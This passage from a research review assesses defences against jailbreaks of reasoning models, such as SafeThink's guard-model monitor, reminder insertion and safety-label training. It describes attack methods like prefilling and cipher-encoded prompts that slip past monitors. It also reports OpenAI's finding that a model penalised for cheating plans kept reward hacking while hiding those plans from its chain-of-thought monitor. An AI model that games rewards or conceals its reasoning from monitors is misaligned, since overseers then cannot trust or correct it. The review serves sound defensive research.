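| Entropy below 0.5 (default) | 90% | 19.2% | 86.2 |
| Entropy below 1.0 | 94% | 27.2% | |
| Entropy below 2.0 | 96% | 28.0% | |
| Entropy above 0.5 | 90% | 24.4% | |
| Entropy above 1.0 | 86% | 18.4% | |
| Entropy above 1.5 | 73% | 8.8% | |
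| Entropy above 2.0 | 57% | 4.4% | |

The default setting preserves far more mathematical ability than any fixed position. But the reminder's effectiveness doesn't seem to depend on low entropy. Inserting it when entropy was above 0.5 gave the same safety score as the default, with 13 more refusals out of 250 harmless questions. Inserting it above 1.0 gave four fewer safe answers out of 100 and two fewer needless refusals, a small difference. Results under the strictest rules, such as entropy above 2.0, look almost the same as with no reminder, and results under the loosest look almost the same as with a reminder every time. The threshold may therefore matter mainly because it controls how often the reminder appears.

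Inserting reminders equally often at randomly chosen line breaks would have tested this directly. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows why such a baseline is worth including, though it examines a different use of entropy, choosing which sentences to keep when shortening a chain of thought. Across six models, neither low-entropy nor high-entropy sentences were reliably better than a random selection. The paper also finds no consensus in earlier work on what entropy captures in a reasoning trace. SafeThink, introduced in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, intervenes when the thinking itself turns harmful, so it doesn't depend on what entropy captures.

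More reminders helped only a little. Allowing up to two per response raised the safety score from 90% to 96%, but also raised refusals of harmless questions from 19.2% to 21.6%. With up to five, the safety score was 95% and the refusal rate was 24.4%.

Kim and colleagues also had the model write its own reminder for each request, and the safety score was then only 68%. They suggest that the harmful request influenced these reminders and made them vague. That may be so, but they also asked the model only for sentences expressing doubt about the request, whereas the fixed reminder is an explicit instruction not to respond. Comparing the tailored reminders with a fixed reminder that only questions the request would show whether tailoring lowers the score.

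### Needless refusals and reasoning scores

With SafeRemind, R1-7B refused 48 of the 250 safe XSTest questions, up from 11. Kim and colleagues say that the method makes the model avoid sensitive topics, and give "What kind of drug is crack?" as an example. The true number of refusals may be somewhat lower, because they counted any answer containing a phrase from a list as a refusal. The list includes "illegal", so a helpful answer that crack is an illegal form of cocaine would count as a refusal.

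The model also got better at telling harmful questions from safe ones by one measure, but not by another. If we use the phrase count for both halves of XSTest, refusals rose from 33.5% to 64.5% on the harmful questions and from 4.4% to 19.2% on the safe ones, and d′ stayed about the same (1.3 before and 1.2 after). If we use Llama Guard's verdicts for the harmful half, d′ rose from 2.4 to 2.7. Ri and colleagues tested modified versions of PSR and SafeRemind on newer reasoning models and found that both often raised over-refusal.

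The reasoning losses were small. R1-7B solved 11 fewer of the 500 MATH500 problems and correctly answered about five fewer of the 198 GPQA questions. The effect on long reasoning may be larger, since Kim and colleagues cut off the thinking at 4,096 tokens.

### Weak attacks and no informed attacker

SafeRemind also protected R1-7B against four jailbreak methods, with between 88% and 97% of answers judged safe. But the attacks were a weak test, because only one of them made the undefended model less safe. That model gave safe answers to 53% of the plain JBB-Behaviors requests, compared with 68% after PAIR had rewritten them, 62% with DeepInception and 57% with GCG. Only AutoDAN lowered the rate, to 44%. Kim and colleagues think DeepSeek had already trained its models against well-known jailbreaks.

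They also built every attack against the undefended model, so none was adapted to the reminder or its trigger. Phan and colleagues also report no attack designed to get past PSR's checks, although they warn that a carefully written prompt could do so by exploiting the model's blind spots.

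## SafeThink: stepping in only when a monitor sees danger

SafeThink uses a separate guard model to score each step of the thinking for safety, whereas PSR asks the model about its own text and SafeRemind measures how certain the model is of its next token. When a step scores too low, SafeThink removes it and has the model write it again after the words "Wait, think safely". Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues introduced the method in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (February 2026) and presented it at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

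SafeThink is designed for models that reason over images as well as text. Training such a model to reason can make it much easier to jailbreak. On Hades, a set of harmful requests with matching images, attacks succeeded 19.13% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.07% against R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built on it.

### Score, reject, rewrite

After the model generates each reasoning step, the monitor scores the prompt and the thinking so far, including that step, from −1 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). If the score is below a threshold τ, SafeThink discards the step, inserts the phrase and samples replacements until one scores at least τ. The main experiments use Llama Guard 3 as the monitor, with τ = 0 and three replacements.

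In an invented example, the first step scores 0.5 and stays. The second scores −0.6, so SafeThink removes it. One replacement scores −0.1 and fails, the next scores 0.3, and the model continues from there. If every replacement fails, Ghosal and colleagues' pseudocode keeps the last one, so an unsafe step can still get through. The pseudocode also doesn't check the final answer.

Unlike PSR's template, the phrase stays in the chain of thought in the paper's printed examples, so the model reasons on from it.

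### A threshold instead of a maximum

Ghosal and colleagues argue that a defence should not make a model as safe as possible, because beyond some point extra caution gains little and costs usefulness. They borrow from Herbert Simon's work on "satisficing", which means meeting an acceptable level on one criterion while optimizing another. As a formula, the requirement at step t is

Pr[R(x, z_<t, z) ≥ τ] ≥ ρ, for a next step z drawn from π(· | x, z_<t),

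where π is the model, x the prompt, z_<t the thinking so far, R the monitor's score, and ρ the share of possible next steps that must pass. Among the phrases s that meet this requirement, the best one minimizes

D_KL(π(· | x, z_<t, s) ‖ π(· | x, z_<t)).

This KL divergence measures how much the phrase changes the probabilities of what the model writes next.

The experiments follow this scheme only loosely. Ghosal and colleagues chose one phrase in advance and used it everywhere. They picked the phrase with the highest safety score among those with low KL divergence, which is closer to maximizing safety than to meeting a threshold. The paper's algorithm also compares the share of safe steps with τ, whereas the formula uses ρ. With τ = 0, every phrase would qualify, and the algorithm would select the one that changed the model least.

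To support the threshold view, they had VLAA-Thinker, another image-and-text model, generate 20 responses to each of 500 jailbreak prompts, and sorted the responses by the monitor's score. The share that GPT-4 judged safe rose steeply up to a score of 0, then levelled off at about 90%. They conclude that scores above the threshold bring no further benefit. But the plateau may equally reflect a limit of the monitor, since about a tenth of the responses it rated safe were still harmful, however high their scores. The 90% is also not far above the model's result without any defence. In the main experiments on the same collection, the undefended model produced nothing harmful in three attempts on about 80% of prompts.

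Ghosal and colleagues provide better evidence in a second experiment, which varied τ from −0.3 to 0.3 on three models. Most of the safety gain came between −0.3 and 0. At 0.3, R1-Onevision's accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, fell from 65.0% to 61.4%, and LlamaV-o1's fell from 64.7% to 60.5%. A stricter monitor therefore does reduce reasoning accuracy, at least on these two models.

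### Resampling without the phrase

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether the monitor could find a safe next step by sampling alone. On Hades, with three models, they drew up to 20 candidates for the step, and even the best one stayed below the threshold. When they first added "Wait, think safely", sampling two candidates could be enough to get one above it.

Safe continuations must therefore have been rare without the phrase. If one step in 20 were safe, a batch of 20 would contain at least one safe step 64% of the time. The finding is also relevant to PSR, which restarts without leaving a reminder.

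The result can't hold for every prompt, though. Without a defence, VLAA-Thinker produced nothing harmful in three attempts on 71% of Hades prompts, so it must often have had safe steps available. The experiment probably covers only moments when the thinking had already turned harmful. If not, the monitor must have been scoring many acceptable steps as unsafe.

### Which wording works

Ghosal and colleagues found candidate phrases by showing unsafe chains of thought to GPT-4 and asking it for corrections of one to five tokens. They then tested each phrase on JailbreakV-28K, a collection that pairs text jailbreaks with images, and scored what the models wrote after it.

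| Phrase | Monitor's score afterwards |
|---|---|
| "Wait, think again" | Below the threshold |
| "Let's rethink step by step again" | Below the threshold |
| "Let's rethink step by step safely" | Above the threshold |
| "Wait, think safely" | Above the threshold, and the highest |

Changing "again" to "safely" made the difference in both pairs. This fits the results of MoreThink, where adding only "Wait" did little against jailbreaks. Both results suggest that a model in the middle of a harmful plan needs to be pointed towards safety, and that more thinking alone just gives it more time to work on the plan.

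The paper doesn't specify whether the monitor also read the phrase itself. If it did, the word "safely" could have raised the score without any change in the reasoning. GPT-4's verdicts in the main experiments make it unlikely that this explains everything, but those experiments tested only the winning phrase.

### Results on six models

The table gives attack success with no defence, with SAFEPATH's primer inserted at the start of the thinking, and with SafeThink. LLaVA-CoT dates from 2024 and the other models from 2025.

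| Model | JailbreakV-28K | Hades |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 50.6 / 34.7 / 10.4 | 69.1 / 50.2 / 5.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | 45.7 / 19.4 / 1.1 | 66.7 / 29.2 / 2.2 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 20.4 / 18.3 / 4.4 | 28.7 / 23.6 / 2.2 |
| Vision-R1 | 41.8 / 35.9 / 3.6 | 62.0 / 55.9 / 8.4 |
| LlamaV-o1 | 63.3 / 52.1 / 5.7 | 66.8 / 35.8 / 6.0 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 42.2 / 30.1 / 6.6 | 26.9 / 10.7 / 2.0 |

These are very large reductions. LlamaV-o1's attack success rate on JailbreakV-28K, for example, fell from 63.33% to 5.74%. (OpenVLThinker's 1.1 looks like an error, since its scores by attack type average about 2.3, but the difference hardly matters.) On MM-SafetyBench, Vision-R1's rate fell from 59.64% to 2.84%. SafeThink's weakest result was on FigStep, which writes the harmful request inside the image. LlamaV-o1's rate there fell from 60.2% to 17.2%.

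Ghosal and colleagues used a strict rule for scoring attacks: they sampled three responses per prompt and counted the attack as successful if GPT-4 found harm in any of them. But they counted harm in the thinking as well as in the answer. SafeThink deletes harmful steps from the thinking, so some of the improvement may be in text that many users never see. In the ReasoningGuard experiments, answers were usually more harmful than reasoning.

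It is also unclear why SafeThink beats SAFEPATH by so much, since both add a phrase that mentions safety. In the paper's examples, models that start with SAFEPATH's primer acknowledge the danger and then give the instructions anyway. SafeThink adds its phrase where the reasoning has gone wrong, can use it more than once, and can make several attempts at each reasoning step. Ghosal and colleagues didn't test "Wait, think safely" at fixed positions without a monitor, so we don't know how much each of these differences contributes.

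SafeThink barely reduced reasoning performance. The paper's headline result for MathVista is a drop from 65.20% to 65.00%, and the average across models fell from 63.51% to 63.46%. SAFEPATH's primer lowered the average to 60.86%, and ZeroThink, the empty chain of thought, lowered it to 54.41%. Intervening conditionally has an advantage here because the model reasons as usual when the monitor detects no danger, as on a geometry problem.

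### The first three steps

Ghosal and colleagues then limited SafeThink to the first m steps of the thinking. They tried this on LlamaV-o1 with JailbreakV-28K, R1-Onevision with Hades, and OpenVLThinker with FigStep. In all three cases, attack success dropped steeply within three steps, often within two, and then levelled off.

The SafeThink paper's explanation for this is that the first steps of a chain of thought set the model's aim and plan, and later steps fill in the details, so a correction at the start carries through. This would fit evidence from other open models that the decision to refuse often forms before the thinking starts.

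The experiment shows that a few early interventions are enough, but not that they have to be early, because no condition left the first steps alone and began steering at step four. The chains were probably short. Responses took about seven to nine seconds on average, which leaves little time to write the thousands of tokens that larger reasoning models produce, so three steps may have covered much of the thinking. In a longer chain, the model would have more opportunities to drift back.

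Steering only the early steps should also limit side effects. If SafeThink steers only the first m steps, the total KL divergence from the original model is at most the sum of the divergences at those steps. Ghosal and colleagues offer this as a reason why the model keeps its reasoning ability. However, the bound applies to jailbreak prompts. On harmless prompts, the side effects depend mainly on how often the monitor raises a false alarm.

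### The 500 prompts used to choose the phrase

Ghosal and colleagues describe the 500 samples they used to choose the phrase as held out, but drew them at random from the four collections used for the main results. They don't report removing these samples from the evaluation, and the published percentages suggest they didn't. According to *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage* (2024), Hades has 150 instructions in each of five categories, and FigStep has 50 queries in each of ten. SafeThink's category scores move in steps of 1/150 on Hades and 1/50 on FigStep, which fits those full sizes.

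The overlap probably inflates the results only slightly, because three words can't encode 500 prompts. The lack of a fifth collection is a bigger problem, because Ghosal and colleagues chose every setting using collections on which they report success. They also set the threshold using JailbreakV-28K and the number of replacements using Hades.

### What the monitor costs and misses

SafeThink added between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds per prompt, an increase of 1% to 7%. But Ghosal and colleagues measured this on jailbreak prompts, where a short refusal can offset some of the monitoring time. With a long mathematics problem, there is no refusal to offset it.

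Memory use is the larger drawback. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes Llama Guard 3 as a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Four of the six reasoning models have 7 billion parameters, so for those four, adding the monitor more than doubles what the developer has to load. The monitor also reads only text, so it can't detect a request hidden in an image until the model starts to describe it.

Guard models are worse at judging reasoning than at judging prompts. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 5,000 labelled responses from reasoning models. It reports F1, which combines the share of unsafe texts a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Llama Guard 3 scored 73.1 on prompts and 63.1 on chains of thought, and it missed harmful text more often than it flagged harmless text. A monitor that flagged every chain of thought would also have scored about 63,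 because 46% of them were unsafe.

SafeThink's results are surprisingly good for a method that relies on this monitor. Part of the reason may be that it checks several steps, so the monitor can catch at a later step what it missed earlier. A better monitor also seems to make little difference on these attacks. When Ghosal and colleagues switched to Qwen3Guard, which scored 75.7 on chains of thought in the TRACE tests, attack success for LlamaV-o1 on JailbreakV-28K fell only from 5.74% to 4.82%.

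Disguised requests are probably harder for a monitor to catch. Wu and colleagues found that when prompts were encoded, such as with a simple cipher, the two best guard models scored only 38.9 and 15.3 on the chains of thought. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that SafeThink depends on the quality of its monitor. They took their attacks from existing collections, however, and did not test an attacker who knew about the monitor or the phrase.

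### Harmless requests that sound alarming

Ghosal and colleagues do not report a test for over-refusal. Mathematics problems can't replace such a test, but even on MathVista, raising the threshold to 0.3 triggered enough interventions to lower accuracy. A harmless question about medication doses could plausibly trigger interventions at a threshold of 0.

Some of the reported safety gains may be needless refusals. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) includes questions about legal, financial and health matters, and describes their key phrases as "typically not harmful". It still counts answers to them as unsafe because they require expertise that a model lacks. FigStep covers the same three subjects. SafeThink cut LlamaV-o1's attack success on FigStep's health questions from 64% to 14%, but this might not be an improvement for people with ordinary medical questions.

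The missing test has been done on a similar method, *SafeCompass* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *SafeCompass* also inserts a safety text only when a score falls below a threshold, but it computes the score from the reasoning model's own hidden states. It runs the model twice from the current point in the thinking, once with a safety text added and once with a blank text of equal length. The difference between the two hidden states gives a direction associated with safety, and the score is the cosine similarity between that direction and the model's current hidden state.

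The SafeCompass paper reports negligible over-refusal on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and interventions in 18.54% of cases. Inserting the text regardless of the score led to mistaken refusals, and inserting it when the score was above the threshold brought no significant gain in safety. These results support conditional intervention in general, but SafeCompass uses a different signal and a different text from SafeThink, so we can't assume SafeThink has the same low over-refusal rate.

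## R2D, IPO and SRP: training a model to question its own steps

SafeThink needs a second model to read every reasoning step. Other methods avoid this by training the model to check its own steps. Reasoning-to-Defend (R2D) teaches a model to end each step with a safety label. Intervened Preference Optimization (IPO) teaches it to prefer a safety reminder at the point where it would otherwise start to help. Safety Reflection Pretraining (SRP) begins earlier, by adding safety verdicts to the text from which the model first learns language.

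### A label after every step

In *Reasoning-to-Defend* (R2D), Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six chat models from 2023 and 2024 that did not reason before answering. To make the training examples, they gave R1-70B about 52,000 everyday requests and 520 harmful ones from AdvBench, and told it to end every reasoning step with one of three labels. "Safe" means the step is harmless. "Unsafe" means the step has gone wrong and the model must change its strategy. "Rethink" means the step may be a problem and the model should look for a safe way to answer. R1-70B mostly chose "rethink", so they used Llama Guard to correct the labels before fine-tuning. When an R2D model runs, the system hides from the user any reasoning or answer that the model has labelled unsafe.

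Ordinary fine-tuning gives a label no more weight than any other token. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a contrastive loss, which compares the correct label t⁺ with its opposite t⁻ at the end of a step:

L_CPO = −log σ(log P(t⁺) − log P(t⁻)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Since σ(log a − log b) = a/(a + b), this is the same as

L_CPO = −log [P(t⁺) / (P(t⁺) + P(t⁻))].

The loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two labels. Suppose a step is harmful and the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.2 and "safe" a probability of 0.6. The loss is −ln(0.2/0.8) = 1.39. If training swaps the two probabilities, the loss falls to 0.29. It applies at the end of every step, including the many that aren't turning points, although Zhu and colleagues call the labels "pivot tokens". They don't specify which label counts as the opposite of "rethink".

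Across the six models and three kinds of jailbreak, average attack success fell from 61% to 5%. All six had a lower average than their teacher, R1-70B, which complied with 21% of the same attacks. To find out what caused the drop, Zhu and colleagues retrained four of the models without parts of the method. The table gives attack success averaged over the three jailbreaks.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
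|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 57.3 |
| Reasoning without labels | 4.3 | 12.7 | 25.3 | 44.3 |
| Reasoning with labels | 3.0 | 8.0 | 18.7 | 31.3 |
| Labels and contrastive loss | 2.3 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 13.7 |

Training on R1-70B's reasoning examples alone accounts for about 70% of the total improvement. The labels and the contrastive loss account for the rest. They help Vicuna-7B most, which gained least from the reasoning examples, and barely help Llama-3-8B.

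The labels can also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a blog post about attacking cash machines and presents the request as educational. The model skips its thinking, repeats the excuse, labels that sentence "safe" and writes the post with more "safe" labels. Hiding text marked unsafe would not help here. The safety scores may also be slightly too high, because models from the Llama Guard family both corrected the training labels and judged these results.

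Zhu and colleagues conclude that R2D does not cause over-refusal, but their XSTest results are mixed. The Qwen and Mistral models answered about as many safe questions as before, and Qwen2.5-14B's rate of full answers rose by 4.8 points. The Llama and Vicuna models became more likely to refuse safe questions. A safety aha moment led one of them to a worse decision. Asked how to "strangle" options to make money, the model wrote that the word usually refers to a trading strategy and labelled the step "rethink". It then speculated about insider trading, labelled that step "unsafe" and refused.

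The main tests used jailbreaks prepared in advance against other models. In further tests with two automated attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, the average attack success rate fell to around 10%. Zhu and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knew about the labels.

### IPO: correcting the step where the model starts to help

R2D adds reasoning to models that had none, while IPO is for models that already reason. The chain of thought in these models may contain harmful material even when the answer is a refusal. *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced IPO and appeared at ICLR 2026.

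The obvious way to make reasoning safer is reinforcement learning with a reward for safe chains of thought. The IPO team found that this gave too little signal, because a model's attempts at the same prompt tend to be alike. The usual algorithm samples a group of responses and compares each reward r_i with the others:

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group.

Training makes responses with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. If all the responses in a group are unsafe, every reward is zero, so every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Suppose a jailbreak leaves a model with a 5% chance of reasoning safely. In a group of eight, the chance that all eight responses are unsafe is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the model learns nothing from about two-thirds of the groups on the prompts where it most needs to improve.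 It also learns nothing from prompts it always handles safely.

IPO produces the missing safe example by editing an unsafe one. Take an invented request for an email that tricks people into giving up their passwords. The training pair is made in four steps:

1. The model restates the request and continues, "First, I need a subject line that looks official."
2. IPO identifies this sentence as the step where the reasoning turns towards compliance, and cuts the text there.
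3. It puts a safety trigger in place of the sentence, such as "Wait, this would help someone steal from people."
4. The model continues from the trigger, and this time reasons its way to a refusal.

The corrected continuation c⁺ and the original one c⁻ now form a pair. Both follow the same prompt and the same restatement, so they differ only from the turning point on. A common loss for such pairs, from direct preference optimization, is

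L = −log σ(β[log(π(c⁺)/π_ref(c⁺)) − log(π(c⁻)/π_ref(c⁻))]),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences between them. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is ln 2 = 0.69 for every pair. Each pair therefore pushes the model towards the correction, including on prompts where it would almost never have found one by itself.

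SafeThink performs its operation for every user, while IPO uses nearly the same operation only to make training data. The IPO paper reports over 30% less harmfulness than methods based on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, with performance on reasoning tasks preserved. The reduction is relative, so a 30% cut would lower a rate of 10% to 7%. The tests used standard jailbreak and adversarial benchmarks. Because those prompts were collected in advance, they don't measure how well the method would resist someone who knew which triggers the model had learned to prefer.

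### SRP: verdicts in the pretraining text

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers often remove harmful documents from that text. Li, Tang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) that this can't be enough, because a model can work out harmful things from harmless facts.

Li and colleagues tested this in a small artificial world of invented drugs and effects. A model there may explain a drug's effects, even harmful ones, but should not name a drug that would cause a given harm. They removed every text that went from a harm to a drug that causes it, and trained a model with 135 million parameters on the rest. It still answered 30.6% of the harmful questions under a prefilling attack, so it had learned to infer drugs from their effects. Removing all mention of harmful effects brought attack success close to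 zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions dropped from 73.5% to 53.9%. With SRP, attack success was 7.6% and accuracy was 75.0%.

SRP keeps the documents and adds safety verdicts to them. Li and colleagues split each document into sentences and join neighbouring sentences into segments of up to 100 words. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small guard model, classifies each segment, and they insert its verdict directly after the segment, between the tags that reasoning models use for thinking. The verdict is either "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. They add an end-of-text marker after each unsafe verdict, which teaches the model to stop there. They annotate fine-tuning examples in the same way, and also start each response with a verdict on the user's prompt.

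Li and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The models' only "thinking" is a verdict of a few words, so they are not reasoning models, but the habit of reflecting appeared before any fine-tuning. When harmful requests were rewritten as texts to complete, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary base model and 2.92% of the time against the SRP model.

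A variant that adds a hint after each verdict reached 1.01%. Each hint is an instruction of about 15 words that anticipates the next segment. A larger model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, writes the hints after reading both segments. They describe the content and flow of the text and needn't mention safety, so it is unclear why they help. Perhaps a model detects danger more easily when it has to state what it is about to write.

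The base-model result does not hold after ordinary fine-tuning. The next table shows this by comparing attack success for 1.7B models trained with reflections in one stage, both stages or neither. GCG is an automated search for text that makes a model comply.

| Where the reflections were | Prefilling | GCG on AdvBench | GCG on DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2 | 35.7 | 21.2 |
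| Pretraining only | 65.5 | 60.2 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Both stages | 7.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Adding reflections only in pretraining gave no protection once Li and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on normal responses. Most of the benefit came from adding them in fine-tuning, and adding them in pretraining as well cut the remaining failures by 40% to 80%. This is partly because the model recognized more unsafe responses, 91.2% with both stages compared with 80.4% with fine-tuning alone. False alarms also rose, from about two to about five for every 100 unsafe responses in the test.

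The spacing between reflections affects how well the model resists attacks. In a test with smaller models, prefilling attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time with segments of up to 100 words, 27.0% with 200, 39.4% with 300 and 33.0% with 1,000. The shortest segments also worked best against GCG. But a limit of 1,000 words did better than 300 on all three tests, so Li and colleagues' explanation that denser reflection keeps the model more alert accounts for only part of the pattern.

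SRP's general test scores stayed close to the baseline's. To test for over-refusal, Li and colleagues used 300 everyday requests, and the SRP model was helpful on 96.0% of them, compared with 93.7% for the baseline. That is reassuring about everyday use, but it doesn't measure how the model handles harmless questions that sound dangerous, where the extra false alarms would matter.

Users who can retrain the model can remove its habit of questioning its own steps. Li and colleagues first assumed a provider that controls fine-tuning, mixes about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data, and makes every response open with the thinking tag. Attack success was then 0% after training on mathematics and 7% after training on harmful examples. Without those two protections, as with a model whose weights are public, the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%. Attack success for the variant with hints still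 reached 33.5% after the mathematics training.

### REFLECTOR: written reflections, then reinforcement learning

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REFLECTOR*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning, again on chat models. In the first stage, they took harmful responses that the model had written under a jailbreak and cut them off at a random step. GPT-5 then wrote a reflection, in which the model admits the mistake in the first person and proposes a safer course, and a safe ending followed. The model learned from 1,500 such examples and 500 ordinary ones. (RECAP, Self-ReSET and SEAR also train models from unsafe starting points.) In the second stage, the model wrote eight responses to each request and received the reward

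r = r_safety + r_reflect.

The first term is 1 for a harmless final output and 0 for a harmful one. The second is +0.3 if the model reflected and its final output was harmless, −0.3 if it reflected and the output was still harmful, and 0 if it did not reflect.

On Llama-3.1-8B, a jailbreak that hides the request in a puzzle succeeded 90.0% of the time before training, 11.8% after the first stage and 7.7% after the second. For toxic requests from real conversations, the figures were 61.5%, 27.6% and 18.8%, so the second stage, reinforcement learning, produced a larger drop in percentage points there. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 84.5% to 90.2%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the habit of checking steps carries over to arithmetic, and their examples show the model correcting a calculation after a reflection. They used only the harmful questions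 from XSTest, all of which the model refused, so the result doesn't measure over-refusal.

Ma and colleagues credit much of the second stage's benefit to the bonus for reflecting. They report that the puzzle attack succeeded 16.3% of the time when the bonus was set to zero. But three of the zero-bonus model's five scores match the first-stage model's to the second decimal place, on tests with hundreds or thousands of questions. Two different models are unlikely to match this closely, so these scores may not come from a separate training run, and the value of the bonus remains uncertain.

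### Does the training change the decision or only the text?

A general objection to this kind of training is that a model rewarded for reasoning that looks safe may learn to write such reasoning without changing what it does. The best-known evidence is in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by making the tests meaningless. GPT-4o read the model's chain of thought, and the model lost reward whenever GPT-4o found a plan to cheat. The model cheated less than one trained without the penalty, but it still cheated, and GPT-4o missed almost all of it because the plans no longer appeared in the chain of thought. OpenAI recommends that developers avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning of their most capable models.

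Companies have found this hard to follow even when they meant to. According to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the models that assigned rewards had access to the chain of thought in some training runs for recent OpenAI models, and Anthropic made a similar mistake. OpenAI presented evidence that the accident had not made its models harder to monitor, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis, so some exposure may be harmless.

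The incentives also differ. OpenAI's model was rewarded for cheating and penalised for mentioning it, so its best strategy was to hide the plan. Safety training favours both an objection in the reasoning and a refusal in the answer, through its examples and rewards, so a model gains little from doing one without the other. A mismatch is more likely where training rewards the reasoning text by itself, or where another part of training strongly rewards helping.

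R2D is open to the objection because its contrastive loss applies only to the labels, not to the answer. Zhu and colleagues' best reply is their comparison of partial versions of R2D, in which adding that loss reduced harmful answers on all four models. Training the labels therefore did affect the models' behavior, but the blog post with its row of "safe" labels shows that the connection between labels and answers can still fail.

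IPO trains on the reasoning directly, so the paper also measures harm in the final responses and reports an improvement there too. It also helps that the preferred text in each pair includes the reasoning that follows the trigger, because the model then can't satisfy the loss by learning the trigger sentence alone.

In SRP, the model learns to stop after giving the verdict "Unsafe". It can still misjudge the text or leave out the verdict, but both errors were less common when pretraining had included the reflections.

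REFLECTOR ties its reflection bonus to a harmless ending, so the model loses reward if it reflects and then gives harmful help. But a response that is harmless throughout and contains no reflection earns 1, while one that starts harmfully, reflects and recovers earns 1.3. This gives the model an incentive to start harmfully and then correct itself, or at least to reflect when there is no need.

Ma and colleagues also blocked the marker that opens a reflection, to imitate an attacker who knew about it. The puzzle attack's success rate rose only from 7.7% to 9.2%, and they conclude that the model has internalized the correction. The result also fits two other explanations. The model may reflect in plain words without the marker, or it may refuse for reasons that never depended on the reflection. Reading the responses would distinguish between these two. Their other attacks included automated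 ones that searched for new strategies, but none were designed around the reflection itself.

The clearest evidence that the written check can influence the decision comes from Li and colleagues' artificial world. They started the model's response either with a forged version of its own "safe" verdict, a prefilling attack that requires knowledge of the defence, or with the word "The". On questions that required two steps of inference, the SRP model, which had seen verdicts throughout pretraining, gave the harmful answer 16.8% of the time after the forged verdict and 0.4% of the time after "The". A model that had learned the verdicts only in fine-tuning did so 64.2% and 2.2% of the time. The forged verdict made both models more likely to give the harmful answer, but it succeeded much less often against the SRP model.

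## RECAP, Self-ReSET and SEAR: practising recovery from unsafe reasoning

Training sets such as SafeChain and STAR-1 contain chains of thought that are safe throughout, so a model trained on them only practises continuing safe text. If a jailbreak later turns its reasoning in a harmful direction, the model tends to continue that way because its safety training includes no examples of how to recover.

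The risk of a harmful turn grows with the length of the thinking. If a model has a 1% chance of taking one in each paragraph, it will take at least one in 39% of its 50-paragraph responses (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If it recovers from four out of five, only about 10% of its responses will contain a harmful turn that it doesn't correct.

### Models follow the opening they are given

Peng, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, measured how strongly the start of a model's thinking determines its answer. They started one model's chain of thought with the first 200 words of another's and let the model continue from there. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to the 313 requests in StrongREJECT.

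| Opening of the thinking | R1-1.5B | R1-7B | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None inserted | 14.0 | 35.9 | 57.8 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 95.2 |
| From R1-1.5B | | 20.8 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 35.1 | 76.7 |
| From R1-32B | 51.1 | 63.6 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 74.4 | 84.4 |

R1-32B lost half of its safe answers when it continued from the weakest model's reasoning. Its score barely changed when it continued from its own reasoning, so inserting text doesn't by itself explain the drop. Good openings helped the weaker models about as much as bad openings hurt the stronger ones. The pattern was the same in mathematics, where R1-32B's MATH500 score fell from 89.8 to 82.8 with openings from R1-1.5B. R1-1.5B scores 77.8 by itself, so the drop was more than half of the gap between the two models.

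These R1 models had no STAR-1 or SafeChain training, but Peng and colleagues also ran the test on models that did. R1-8B trained on STAR-1 gave safe answers to 77.0% of the requests normally and 59.4% when given R1-1.5B's openings. For R1-14B, the figures were 82.7% and 59.1%. Training on safe examples had made both models safer, but they still sometimes followed bad reasoning.

### How RECAP trains recovery

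RECAP, the method that Peng and colleagues propose, puts flawed openings into reinforcement learning. The model has to work its way out of them to earn a reward. There are two kinds of opening:

- For a harmful request, R1-7B writes five chains of thought, and Llama Guard helps select an unsafe one.
- For a harmless request that sounds alarming, a version of R1-7B fine-tuned only on STAR-1's harmful requests writes the chain of thought. This version refuses too much, so its reasoning usually leans towards a needless refusal.

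RECAP keeps the first 500 words of each flawed chain of thought and uses them as the opening for half of the safety prompts, leaving the other half unchanged. The full training set has 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that sound alarming, and 3,000 mathematics problems, which never get a flawed opening.

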